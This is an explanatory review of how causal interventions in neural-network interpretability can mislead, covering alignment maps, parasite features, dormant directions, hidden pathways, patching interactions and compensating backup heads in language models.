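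Sutter and colleagues consider all five reasonable in practice, although the third can fail in theory for language models.

An example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose a task has 100 inputs. The map can translate the activations into two labels, one for the algorithm's variable and one for the input being processed. Ordinary runs use only 100 combinations of these labels. Swapping the first label between runs can create up to 9,900 more, and no ordinary run determines which activations correspond to them. The map can therefore send each new combination to whatever activations make the network give the predicted output. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output.

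The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They used small invertible neural networks as maps and began with the hierarchical equality task, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the accuracy of the usual two-step algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached more than 80% accuracy.

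The search failed for one algorithm, which copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the maps were too small, because the network's activations seem to identify the first object.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models, which were released at many sizes and stages of training. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest models after full training, even though those models never learn the task.

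These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. They are also more damaging, because a model with random weights has not learned any procedure for choosing names, so the match can only have come from the map. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy before, during and after that point. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

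### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even linear maps are not safe. It begins with a thought experiment in which one neuron is added to a middle layer of a language model that writes correct English. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything the model does.

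An absurd algorithm could put a singular verb after masculine subjects and a plural verb after feminine ones, producing "the man next to the counter is" and "the woman next to the counter are". The model does not follow this algorithm, but patching can make it look as though gender controls the verb.

Some made-up numbers show how. Let g be the new neuron's activation, and let n be the activations' component along a direction that controls the verb. The verb is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so suppose n is −0.5 in both runs:

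- "The man": g = −1, n = −0.5
- "The woman": g = 1, n = −0.5

A rotation can pick out the direction halfway between the two axes. The runs differ by 2 in g but not in n, and the diagonal part of this difference is an increase of 1 in each. If a researcher patches this diagonal component from the woman's run into the man's, the man's activations become g = 0 and n = 0.5, and the model writes "are". Patching in the opposite direction gives g = 0 and n = −1.5, and the model writes "is". The absurd algorithm predicts both results.

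The information about gender came from a neuron that does nothing, while the effect came from a direction that says nothing about gender. Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients as follows:

- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs by some feature. There is a threshold δ_disc > 0 such that the activations' component along this direction is above δ_disc for every input with the feature and below −δ_disc for every input without it.
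- A **steering direction** controls some aspect of the output. There is a threshold δ_steer > 0 such that the output takes one form whenever the component along this direction is above δ_steer, and the other form whenever it is below −δ_steer.

A parasite feature uses a discriminative direction to move the activations along a steering direction, although the network processes the two independently. Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is hard to define inside a network. They suggest checking whether the two features are unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are, and whether moving along the discriminative direction shifts the point at which the output changes. Unlike a dormant pathway, the steering direction may be active in ordinary runs, as in the example, where the model uses n in every sentence.

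### What linear maps add to rotations

The rotation worked because g varied enough. If g were −0.2 for the man and 0.2 for the woman, patching along the diagonal would raise n only from −0.5 to −0.3, and the verb would stay singular. No other rotation would raise n further, because the difference has to be measured along the same direction in which the change is made.

A general invertible linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w, which can be as long as necessary:

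patched = base + ⟨r, source − base⟩ · w

The angle brackets stand for the component of the difference along r. If r is the gender axis and w adds 2 to n for every 1 it adds to g, the difference of 0.4 in g raises n by 0.8, to 0.3, and the model writes "are" again.

The theorem in *Parasite Features* says that such a map exists under three assumptions. There must be a steering direction for the output, and there must be a discriminative direction for the input feature. The third assumption is that the two directions are not parallel and that

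gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 · δ_disc)

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between any ordinary input and a steering threshold, measured along the steering direction. *Max* is the largest absolute component of any ordinary input along that direction. *Spread* is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. The right-hand side is the amplification that guarantees every input crosses the threshold. The left-hand side is how much amplification the map can use before the small differences between one man and another also change the verb.

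Suppose g is between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men, n is always −0.5, δ_disc is 0.8 and δ_steer is 0.1. Then the gap is 0.4, the spread is 0.2 and the largest component is 0.5. The left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 0.375, so the inequality holds by a wide margin. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, which these numbers also meet.

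The proof counts a swap between two inputs of the same class as a success if the output doesn't change, even if that output disagrees with the algorithm. After a swap between two sentences about women, for example, the absurd gender algorithm predicts "are", but the model still writes "is". The match is therefore exact only if the network's ordinary outputs already agree with the algorithm, which the 2025 theorem assumed explicitly. Ordinary sentences are enough to refute the gender algorithm without patching. A parasite feature is dangerous when the proposed algorithm is plausible and gets the ordinary outputs right.

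### Verbs and carried digits

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasite features in two real models. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates, one of which they swapped between runs.

The first test used Pythia-1b and the absurd task. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the maps made gender strongly influence the number of the verb in new sentences, more than rotations alone could. The same happened in Qwen2-1.5b, where the best map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, however, rotations did just as well as the maps, multiplying the odds by about 13. One possible reason, which Sutter and colleagues left open, is that the rotations were also finding parasites.

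The second task was adding two-digit numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of such sums right. The proposed algorithm came from a published interpretability benchmark and was a sensible one, the method children learn at school. It adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a carry variable to add 1 to the tens when the ones come to 10 or more. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so if the model uses this algorithm, copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

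Earlier attempts to find the carry variable with rotations had failed. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded, with high accuracy on sums that were not in the training data. Without further checks, it would look as if these maps had discovered the carry variable.

Sutter and colleagues examined the two coordinates each map produced. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over this two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the ordinary prompts formed two clusters, separated along one diagonal, in a region where the output did not change. The output changed only along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first. So the inputs differed along one direction, but the answer depended on another.

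The result was different for a genuine feature, ordinary number agreement. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on it, singular and plural subjects also formed two clusters, but each cluster lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. The direction that separated the inputs also changed the output, as one would expect if the model really used the variable.

Next they removed the carry subspace from Llama's activations and let the model finish its sums.

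| Activations | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.1% |
| Subspace found by the map removed | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspace removed | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The loss is slightly larger than for random subspaces, so the model may make some use of this subspace. But almost half of all pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so if the subspace held the only information about the carry, removing the subspace should have made a large share of the answers wrong. Sutter and colleagues rightly treat this as strong evidence rather than proof, because other components can compensate for a missing one.

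Their other check is more convincing. They repeated the search, but looked for a map under which the carry changed the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. No method of addition needs a carry that adds 7, for example, yet the search succeeded for every number, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. The success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the carry as the algorithm does. The model may still compute a carry somewhere, perhaps in a form that no linear map can recover.

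### Two mechanisms described as one

Patching along the diagonal in the thought experiment changes n as well as g. As an intervention on gender, it violates Woodward's second condition because it affects the verb through n rather than through gender. The network has one mechanism that computes g from the subject and another that computes the verb from n. Each mechanism stays the same when the other changes, and setting g alone has no effect on the verb.

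The alignment map describes these two autonomous mechanisms as a single one that runs from the subject's gender to the verb. In Cartwright's toaster, the lever and the rack move together because they are bolted together. Nothing in the network connects g to n, so g and n move together only when a researcher patches along the diagonal. The relation between gender and the verb is quite invariant in one sense, because it holds for any man and any woman in the test. But it is a property of the network and map combined, and it disappears when the researcher changes one coordinate at a time.

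### Possible remedies

One response is to restrict the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. They have no principled way to weigh the two. Researchers who train probes argued for years about a similar question, how complex a probe should be, without settling it.

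Restricting the search to simpler maps helps, since rotations cannot find the algorithm in untrained language models as the non-linear maps did. But a rotation can still find a parasite, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the name task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. A strict limit can also miss real variables, because growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly. A better rule is to run the same search for a target that the network could not plausibly have, such as a carry that adds 7, and to distrust any kind of map that succeeds.

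Another response is to require that the map work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained non-linear maps on one set of names and tested them on a different set, and the maps failed. The earlier successes had depended on the particular names, so testing on new inputs is a good way to detect a map that has memorised its examples.

It is a much weaker test for parasite features. In a further experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the sentence was about entertainment or food. The test sentences used entirely new nouns and adjectives, but patching still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map generalised because Llama's activations separate concerts from banquets as well as they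 separate films from dinners, and the direction that controls sentiment works for all of them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two models use the same algorithm without matching a specific algorithm to either one. The method makes variants of each model that should share its algorithm, then checks whether the similarity of their activations is enough to tell the two groups apart. In one test, the models had to recognise whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 between models that sorted in different ways, and 0.01 between models that sorted and models that counted.

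This method has no adjustable map from algorithm to network, so the search cannot produce a false match in the same way. But with pretrained models, the method makes variants by altering components outside the circuit, so someone has to know the circuit first. In the XOR network, 85 circuits would have qualified as that circuit.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also ask whether we need a single explanation. People who only want to predict or control a network could use any explanation that serves that purpose. Physicists already use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

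That comparison makes most explanations of networks look better than they are. Two circuits that could each compute XOR imply different things about which neurons the network can do without, so we can test them by removing neurons. Choosing between explanations by purpose makes sense only when they agree about every experiment that matters for that purpose. Even someone who only wants to control the verb doesn't need the parasite feature, because changing n directly would have the same effect.

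## Can an intervention cause an effect that never occurs in normal running?

Yes, because an intervention can put a network into a state that no input produces. In the small network from the earlier sections, the input (5, 1) gives h1 = 6 and h2 = 4, and the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. The output, h1 − h2, is 2 both times. Copying h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (5, 1) changes the activations to (2, 4) and the output to −2. Each activation comes from a real run, but positive inputs never make h2 larger than h1, so they never produce a negative output.

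The patch did not change the output function, so autonomy still holds. But the result describes a combination of activations outside the network's normal range, and what the network does there may play no part in its ordinary behaviour. A parasite feature acts through a direction that the network may use all the time, but an unnatural state can also produce effects through directions that normally do nothing.

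### Activating a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can succeed in this way. In a simplified version of their example, a network has a hidden state of two activations, (d, m), and outputs m. The value of d is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but no later step uses it. Changing m would change the output, but m is 0 on every input, so the network always outputs 0. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like d causally disconnected and a direction like m dormant.

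Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, from an input with d = 1 into one with d = −1:

- The source state is (1, 0) and the base state is (−1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0).
- The component of this difference along v is 2/√2 = √2.
- Adding √2 · v = (1, 1) to the base state gives (0, 1).

The output is now 1. Patching in the opposite direction gives (0, −1) and an output of −1, so the output seems to follow d. But the output stays at 0 if we copy d alone, m alone (which replaces a 0 with a 0), or the whole hidden state. The diagonal patch changes the output because it adds part of the difference in d to m.

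In Haavelmo's terms, m has potential influence on the output but no factual influence, and d has neither. The patch combines d's variation with m's potential influence, so the result looks like a variable that has both variation and potential influence.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing the sentence about John and Mary. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and used distributed alignment search to find a direction that would make the model choose the wrong name. They searched in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and in an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. Earlier research had found that this MLP layer contributed very little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions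 of their activations cannot affect anything later.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
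| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, a direction counted as disconnected if the three attention heads that mainly copy the answer did not respond to it. The residual-stream direction works about as well without its disconnected part, as expected if the model uses the direction. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on activations that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so the direction was not simply fitted to its examples.

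In a related experiment on factual recall, patching GPT-2 XL along a single direction could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that such patches are closely related to a popular way of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This helps explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. A successful edit shows that changing the layer can alter the answer, but not that the layer normally supplies it.

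### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that these patches reveal facts about representations spread over many neurons. Real inputs make activations vary in some directions and not others, and there is no reason why these directions should be orthogonal to the ones that later weights map to zero. A faithful direction may therefore have a disconnected part too.

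They support this with the original example from Makelov and colleagues, which has three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and an output of twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries the input to the output, so copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. The direction of this activation can be split into a part that has no effect on the output and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. The direction therefore fails the test, even though everyone accepts it as genuine.

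The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction, which mixes the first two activations, gives 2.6, so the test rates it above the genuine one. However, Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. When the remainder is rescaled to that length, both directions give the full 5. Only one direction in this network affects its output, so every candidate has the same remainder and the test cannot distinguish them. In the (d, m) network, the remainder of the diagonal is m itself, and patching along it correctly gives 0. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part does not prove an illusion, but their example doesn't explain away the results from the MLP layer, where 768 dimensions affect what follows.

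Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failed search, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work. The criticism is fair for the name task, since a researcher who checked the accuracy would have rejected this direction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components that push towards the same answer, and that three as strong as this one would be enough to reverse it. The objection applies less to the experiment on facts, where the patches did change the answers.

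The disagreement is partly about what the parts of the network are. If we define a = d + m and b = d − m, the output is (a − b)/2. On every real input a and b are equal, so they cancel. The diagonal patch changes a but not b. Described this way, the network has the same form as the earlier one with two cancelling paths, p and q, and the patch separates two real influences.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They think cancellation is the less likely account of the MLP layer, partly because strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly. This argument is weak, since training can produce exact cancellation. Their better argument is that a search still finds such a direction, with an even stronger effect, after the layer's weights are replaced with random numbers. Training cannot have arranged a cancellation in random weights, so the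 direction's effect there is not evidence of anything the model learned.

### How far common methods go

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how often interventions produce activations outside the natural range, meaning the range that real inputs produce. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates in this way always stays inside a convex region only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a box, any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the others, which will rarely be true of the natural activations of trained networks.

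Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two kinds of input to the activations. Another replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites them as a combination of a few features. The third is a version of distributed alignment search. They compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's value by up to 15.

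A large distance doesn't make a conclusion wrong. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about. If ψ is that computation and X is a set of natural activations, the harmless changes include every v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

In the (d, m) network, changing d to 50 would undermine a claim about d itself but not any claim about the output, so whether a divergence does harm depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

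A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a neuron, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour after the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, a1 to a4, and three units whose sum is the score for class A:

u1 = ReLU(0.75·a1 + 0.25·a2 + 0.5·a4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(a2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)

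Inputs in class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. Unit u3 is 0 in all four cases. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and a researcher might add it to a class B state to see whether the network then chooses A.

| Class B state | After adding the difference | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
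|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions produce class A, but the one in the top row works entirely through u3, which the network never uses for real members of A. Someone who saw only the outputs would judge the two interventions equally successful.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point between natural class A states. This removes the success through u3, which they take as confirmation that it depended on the divergence, but it also removes the success through u1. In both cases the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two class A states, with a score of 0. Points between natural activations may be just as unnatural as points outside them, so an intervention that works through a normal unit can fail this test.

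A hidden pathway can also leave behaviour unchanged in one context and alter it in another. In an extension of the example, the network can choose a third class, C, whose score is u3 plus a signal from the context, minus 1. The patched state in the top row still leads to A when the signal is 0, but when the signal is 1, C scores 0.5 and A scores 0.25, so the network chooses C. Without the patch, u3 would be 0 and the same signal would not produce C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that nobody could test every context in which one might appear.

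### Keeping interventions closer to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to distributed alignment search. They average natural activations from inputs that already have the values the patched state is supposed to have. The penalty grows with the patched state's distance from this average and with the angle between the two.

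In the (d, m) network, the target for setting d to 1 is (1, 0). If the search direction makes an angle φ with the d axis, patching takes (−1, 0) to

(cos 2φ, sin 2φ)

The output is sin 2φ, so a search for an output of 1 returns φ = 45 degrees. The penalty is smallest at 0 degrees, where the patched state is (1, 0) and the output is 0. A large enough weight on the penalty would stop the search from finding an effect that the network doesn't have.

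In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions found this way also worked better on classes outside the training set, which suggests they captured more of what the network uses. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway.

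### Detecting the wrong mechanism

In a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so it is hard to tell whether a method reliably detects them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway turns on only when the value along a particular direction in a later layer exceeds a threshold, which is set just above the highest value that any test prompt reaches. The pathways therefore stay inactive on all those prompts, and the models' answers are unchanged.

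Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions on the models. One task was choosing a singular or plural verb, and the other was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Whenever an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the added pathways and checked whether it still produced that answer. If it didn't, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

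Some pathways were easy to see in single neurons because they used new units or pushed existing ones outside their normal ranges. Others spread their influence over 128 existing neurons, each of which stayed within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

Some detectors examine the site of the intervention, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation. Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines later neurons. It repeats the intervention while holding each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the (d, m) network, this would hold m at 0 after the diagonal patch, and the whole effect would disappear.

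The table gives the chance that a detector assigns a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways within normal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the unnatural part to ordinary runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
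| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projecting onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing for judging whether a successful intervention worked through the ordinary mechanism. Interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, perhaps because a small change could activate a hidden pathway while the ordinary mechanism needed a larger one. A researcher who trusted an intervention because it stayed close to natural activations could easily be misled.

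The high scores for Hidden-Pathway Contribution are less impressive than they look, because when a pathway consists of new silent units, holding them in their normal range means switching them off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these cases as a sanity check. No method was reliable on the harder test, which uses pathways within normal ranges. Projecting onto nearby natural activations raised most of the scores, but the score on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.48.

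The results for distributed alignment search are more worrying. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their effect from those pathways. The figure was only 0.2% to 7% for verbs in GPT-2, where the ordinary signal was strong, but higher in the larger models. The search will use whatever direction produces the required answer most easily, whether or not it is part of the model's own mechanism. On GPT-2, a penalty on unusual downstream activity reduced the share for the gender task from nearly 100% to under 5%. But when the search could not use the genuine direction, almost all the successes that remained under the penalty came from hidden pathways.

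Planting pathways in a model shows what a search could find, but doesn't show whether real models contain such pathways. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. Even when they excluded the most obvious directions from the search in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes did, which is consistent with the model's genuine signal extending beyond those directions. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 such successes on the verb task looking suspicious. Liu and Chen call these candidates because they cannot check them without planted pathways.

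The same check, run on the models with planted pathways, caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when the pathways stayed within normal ranges. So the reassuring results rule out only pathways that are visible in single neurons.

### Interactions between a patch and everything else

Ordinary patching puts one component's activation from one run among activations from another, so it can create an unusual combination even when every activation is natural. The effect may then depend on that combination. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this dependence with the interaction described earlier, the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

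Suppose an output is M × B, where M is the component under study and B stands for everything else. On the clean input M = 3 and B = 2, and on the corrupted input both are 1.

- Clean run: 3 × 2 = 6.
- Clean run with the corrupted M: 1 × 2 = 2, a drop of 4.
- Corrupted run: 1 × 1 = 1.
- Corrupted run with the clean M: 3 × 1 = 3, a rise of 2.

The interaction is 4 − 2 = 2, which equals the change in M times the change in B, or 2 × 1. If M were 2 on the clean input, the interaction would fall to 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the size of the interaction is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance the rest moves, times the greatest curvature of the later computation between the four runs.

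One attention head in GPT-2 small copies the correct name to the output. Inserting its clean activation into the corrupted run raised the model's preference for that name by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but inserting its corrupted activation into the clean run lowered the preference by only 0.294. Heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no effect in the corrupted run because the corrupted sentences contained no repeated name and later heads had nothing to use. Neither procedure measures a head's importance independently of what the other heads are doing.

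Groups of heads also interact. Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered its preference for the right name by 3.68, but ablating just the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the preference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The circuit is normally intact, so the 1.44 drop better reflects what those 118 heads ordinarily contribute.

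Researchers can reduce interactions by choosing clean and corrupted inputs that are nearly the same, but this can hide components. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the names, the two ways of ranking heads nearly agree, but both leave out a head that ranks second when the corrupted sentence uses unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interactions as evidence about how components work together. Interactions need careful measurement because each one combines four outputs, and *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) warns that small rounding errors in those outputs can obscure the result.

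### Do interventions have to stay natural?

An explanation can be sound even if some interventions push activations outside their natural range. Some of these departures don't affect the computation being explained, and others reveal things that researchers can't learn any other way. For example, a researcher can detect the two cancelling paths, p and q, only by changing one without the other, which creates a state that no input produces.

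Using only natural activations doesn't rule out false hypotheses either. The false hypothesis y = 4 − h2 fitted both patched runs, even though each run had a hidden state that one of the two inputs produces without patching.

It is also hard to say what counts as natural. Researchers estimate the normal range from the prompts they happen to use, and Liu and Chen admit that they estimated theirs from the same templates they intervened on. If m is 0 on every test prompt but 1 on some rare input, the direction is dormant only on those prompts. An explanation that leaves m out would be correct for them but wrong for the rare input.

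It is therefore best to judge an unnatural intervention by the claim it is meant to support. The diagonal patch is not evidence that the network normally computes its answer from d, because the effect disappears when m stays in its normal range. The hidden pathway does not undermine the weaker claim that the patch can control the output. But anyone who relies on that control needs to test it in many contexts, since a patch that produces class A in one context may produce class C in another.

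## What happens when parts trained together depend on one another?

A layer that works well in one network may give the wrong output in another. Suppose one network computes h = ReLU(2x) and then y = 3h, while a second computes h = ReLU(4x) and then y = 1.5h. Both give 6x for positive x. If someone swaps their second layers, the first network gives 1.5 × 2x = 3x and the second gives 3 × 4x = 12x.

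After the swap, one second layer still multiplies h by 3 and the other still multiplies it by 1.5. But it is now wrong to describe y = 3h as the step that turns h into six times the input, because that description also depended on the weight in the previous layer. Neither second layer keeps its role in the other network, so neither is autonomous in Koopmans's sense.

Training produces this kind of dependence because the loss measures only the final output. Any two positive weights with a product of 6 give zero error here. The gradient for the first weight is the error times x times the second weight, so what the first layer learns depends on the second weight's value at the time. Joint training can also make one component's output depend on another's in a way that never shows up in ordinary runs but may show up under ablation.

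### Layers that fit only each other

Researchers call this mutual dependence between layers co-adaptation. Yosinski and colleagues measured it in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained an eight-layer image classifier, froze its lower layers, replaced the upper layers with random weights and trained those again on the same task. When they split the network near the middle, the retrained version was less accurate than the original, even though the original upper layers would have restored full accuracy. The drop in accuracy disappeared when they let the lower layers train as well.

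This result shows that the middle layers had learned features that were hard to use without the particular layers trained alongside them. It is about what training can find, and it doesn't show that any layer's function changes when a researcher overwrites another layer's activations during a run.

Some of the mismatch between separately trained networks is only a difference in units. In the example above, halving the second network's h before passing it to the layer y = 3h gives 3 × 2x = 6x. Model stitching tests whether such a simple conversion works in real networks by joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another and training only a small connecting layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak reported in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) that networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights could be joined this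 way with little loss of accuracy.

So an upper layer may be able to play the same role in another network once someone has matched the coordinates. As with alignment maps, a very flexible connecting layer could do part of the computation itself, so stitching is informative only when the connecting layer is simple.

### Backup heads

Compensation is a more direct problem for ablation experiments. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, removed all three at once and were surprised that the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads were supplying the name instead. Wang and colleagues named the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers".

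A small example shows how to measure such a response. Let x be the strength of the evidence for the right name, m the output of a name mover, b the output of a backup head and y the preference for the right name:

m = x

b = 0.7(x − m)

y = m + b

If x is 4, then m = 4, b = 0 and y = 4. If a researcher sets m to 0, b rises to 2.8 and y falls only to 2.8. The direct effect of the ablation, with b held at 0, is a drop of 4, while the total effect is a drop of 1.2. The rise in b therefore offsets 2.8, or 70%, of the direct effect.

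McGrath and colleagues found about the same share in the language model Chinchilla 7B. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and added up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later layers. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring roughly 70% of the lost preference for the model's top answer. Part of this came from later attention layers contributing more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. The rest came from later MLP layers that normally reduce the top answer's score but reduced it less after the ablation.

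Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, which switches off random activations during training so that a network cannot rely on any one of them. But Chinchilla compensates despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, though it may encourage it in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can keep working without them.

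Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest another explanation, in which the current state is a guess at the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. The equation for b fits this explanation, because x − m is the part of the job that m has left undone. In support, they point out that the backup heads copy names in some other texts even without ablation. The backups also start to copy names when they receive the activations that normally reach the name movers. However, some heads with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous word, do not seem to have backups.

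### Where the compensation comes from

Some of the apparent compensation comes from rescaling. A language model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size before converting them into scores for each word, called logits. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15 and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head also reduces the divisor enough to scale the logits up by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

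Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation in Pythia-160M, a small language model in which only the final normalisation comes after the last attention layer. Setting the output of a head in that layer to zero could even raise the logit that the head had been increasing. Across several models, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they describe as rough.

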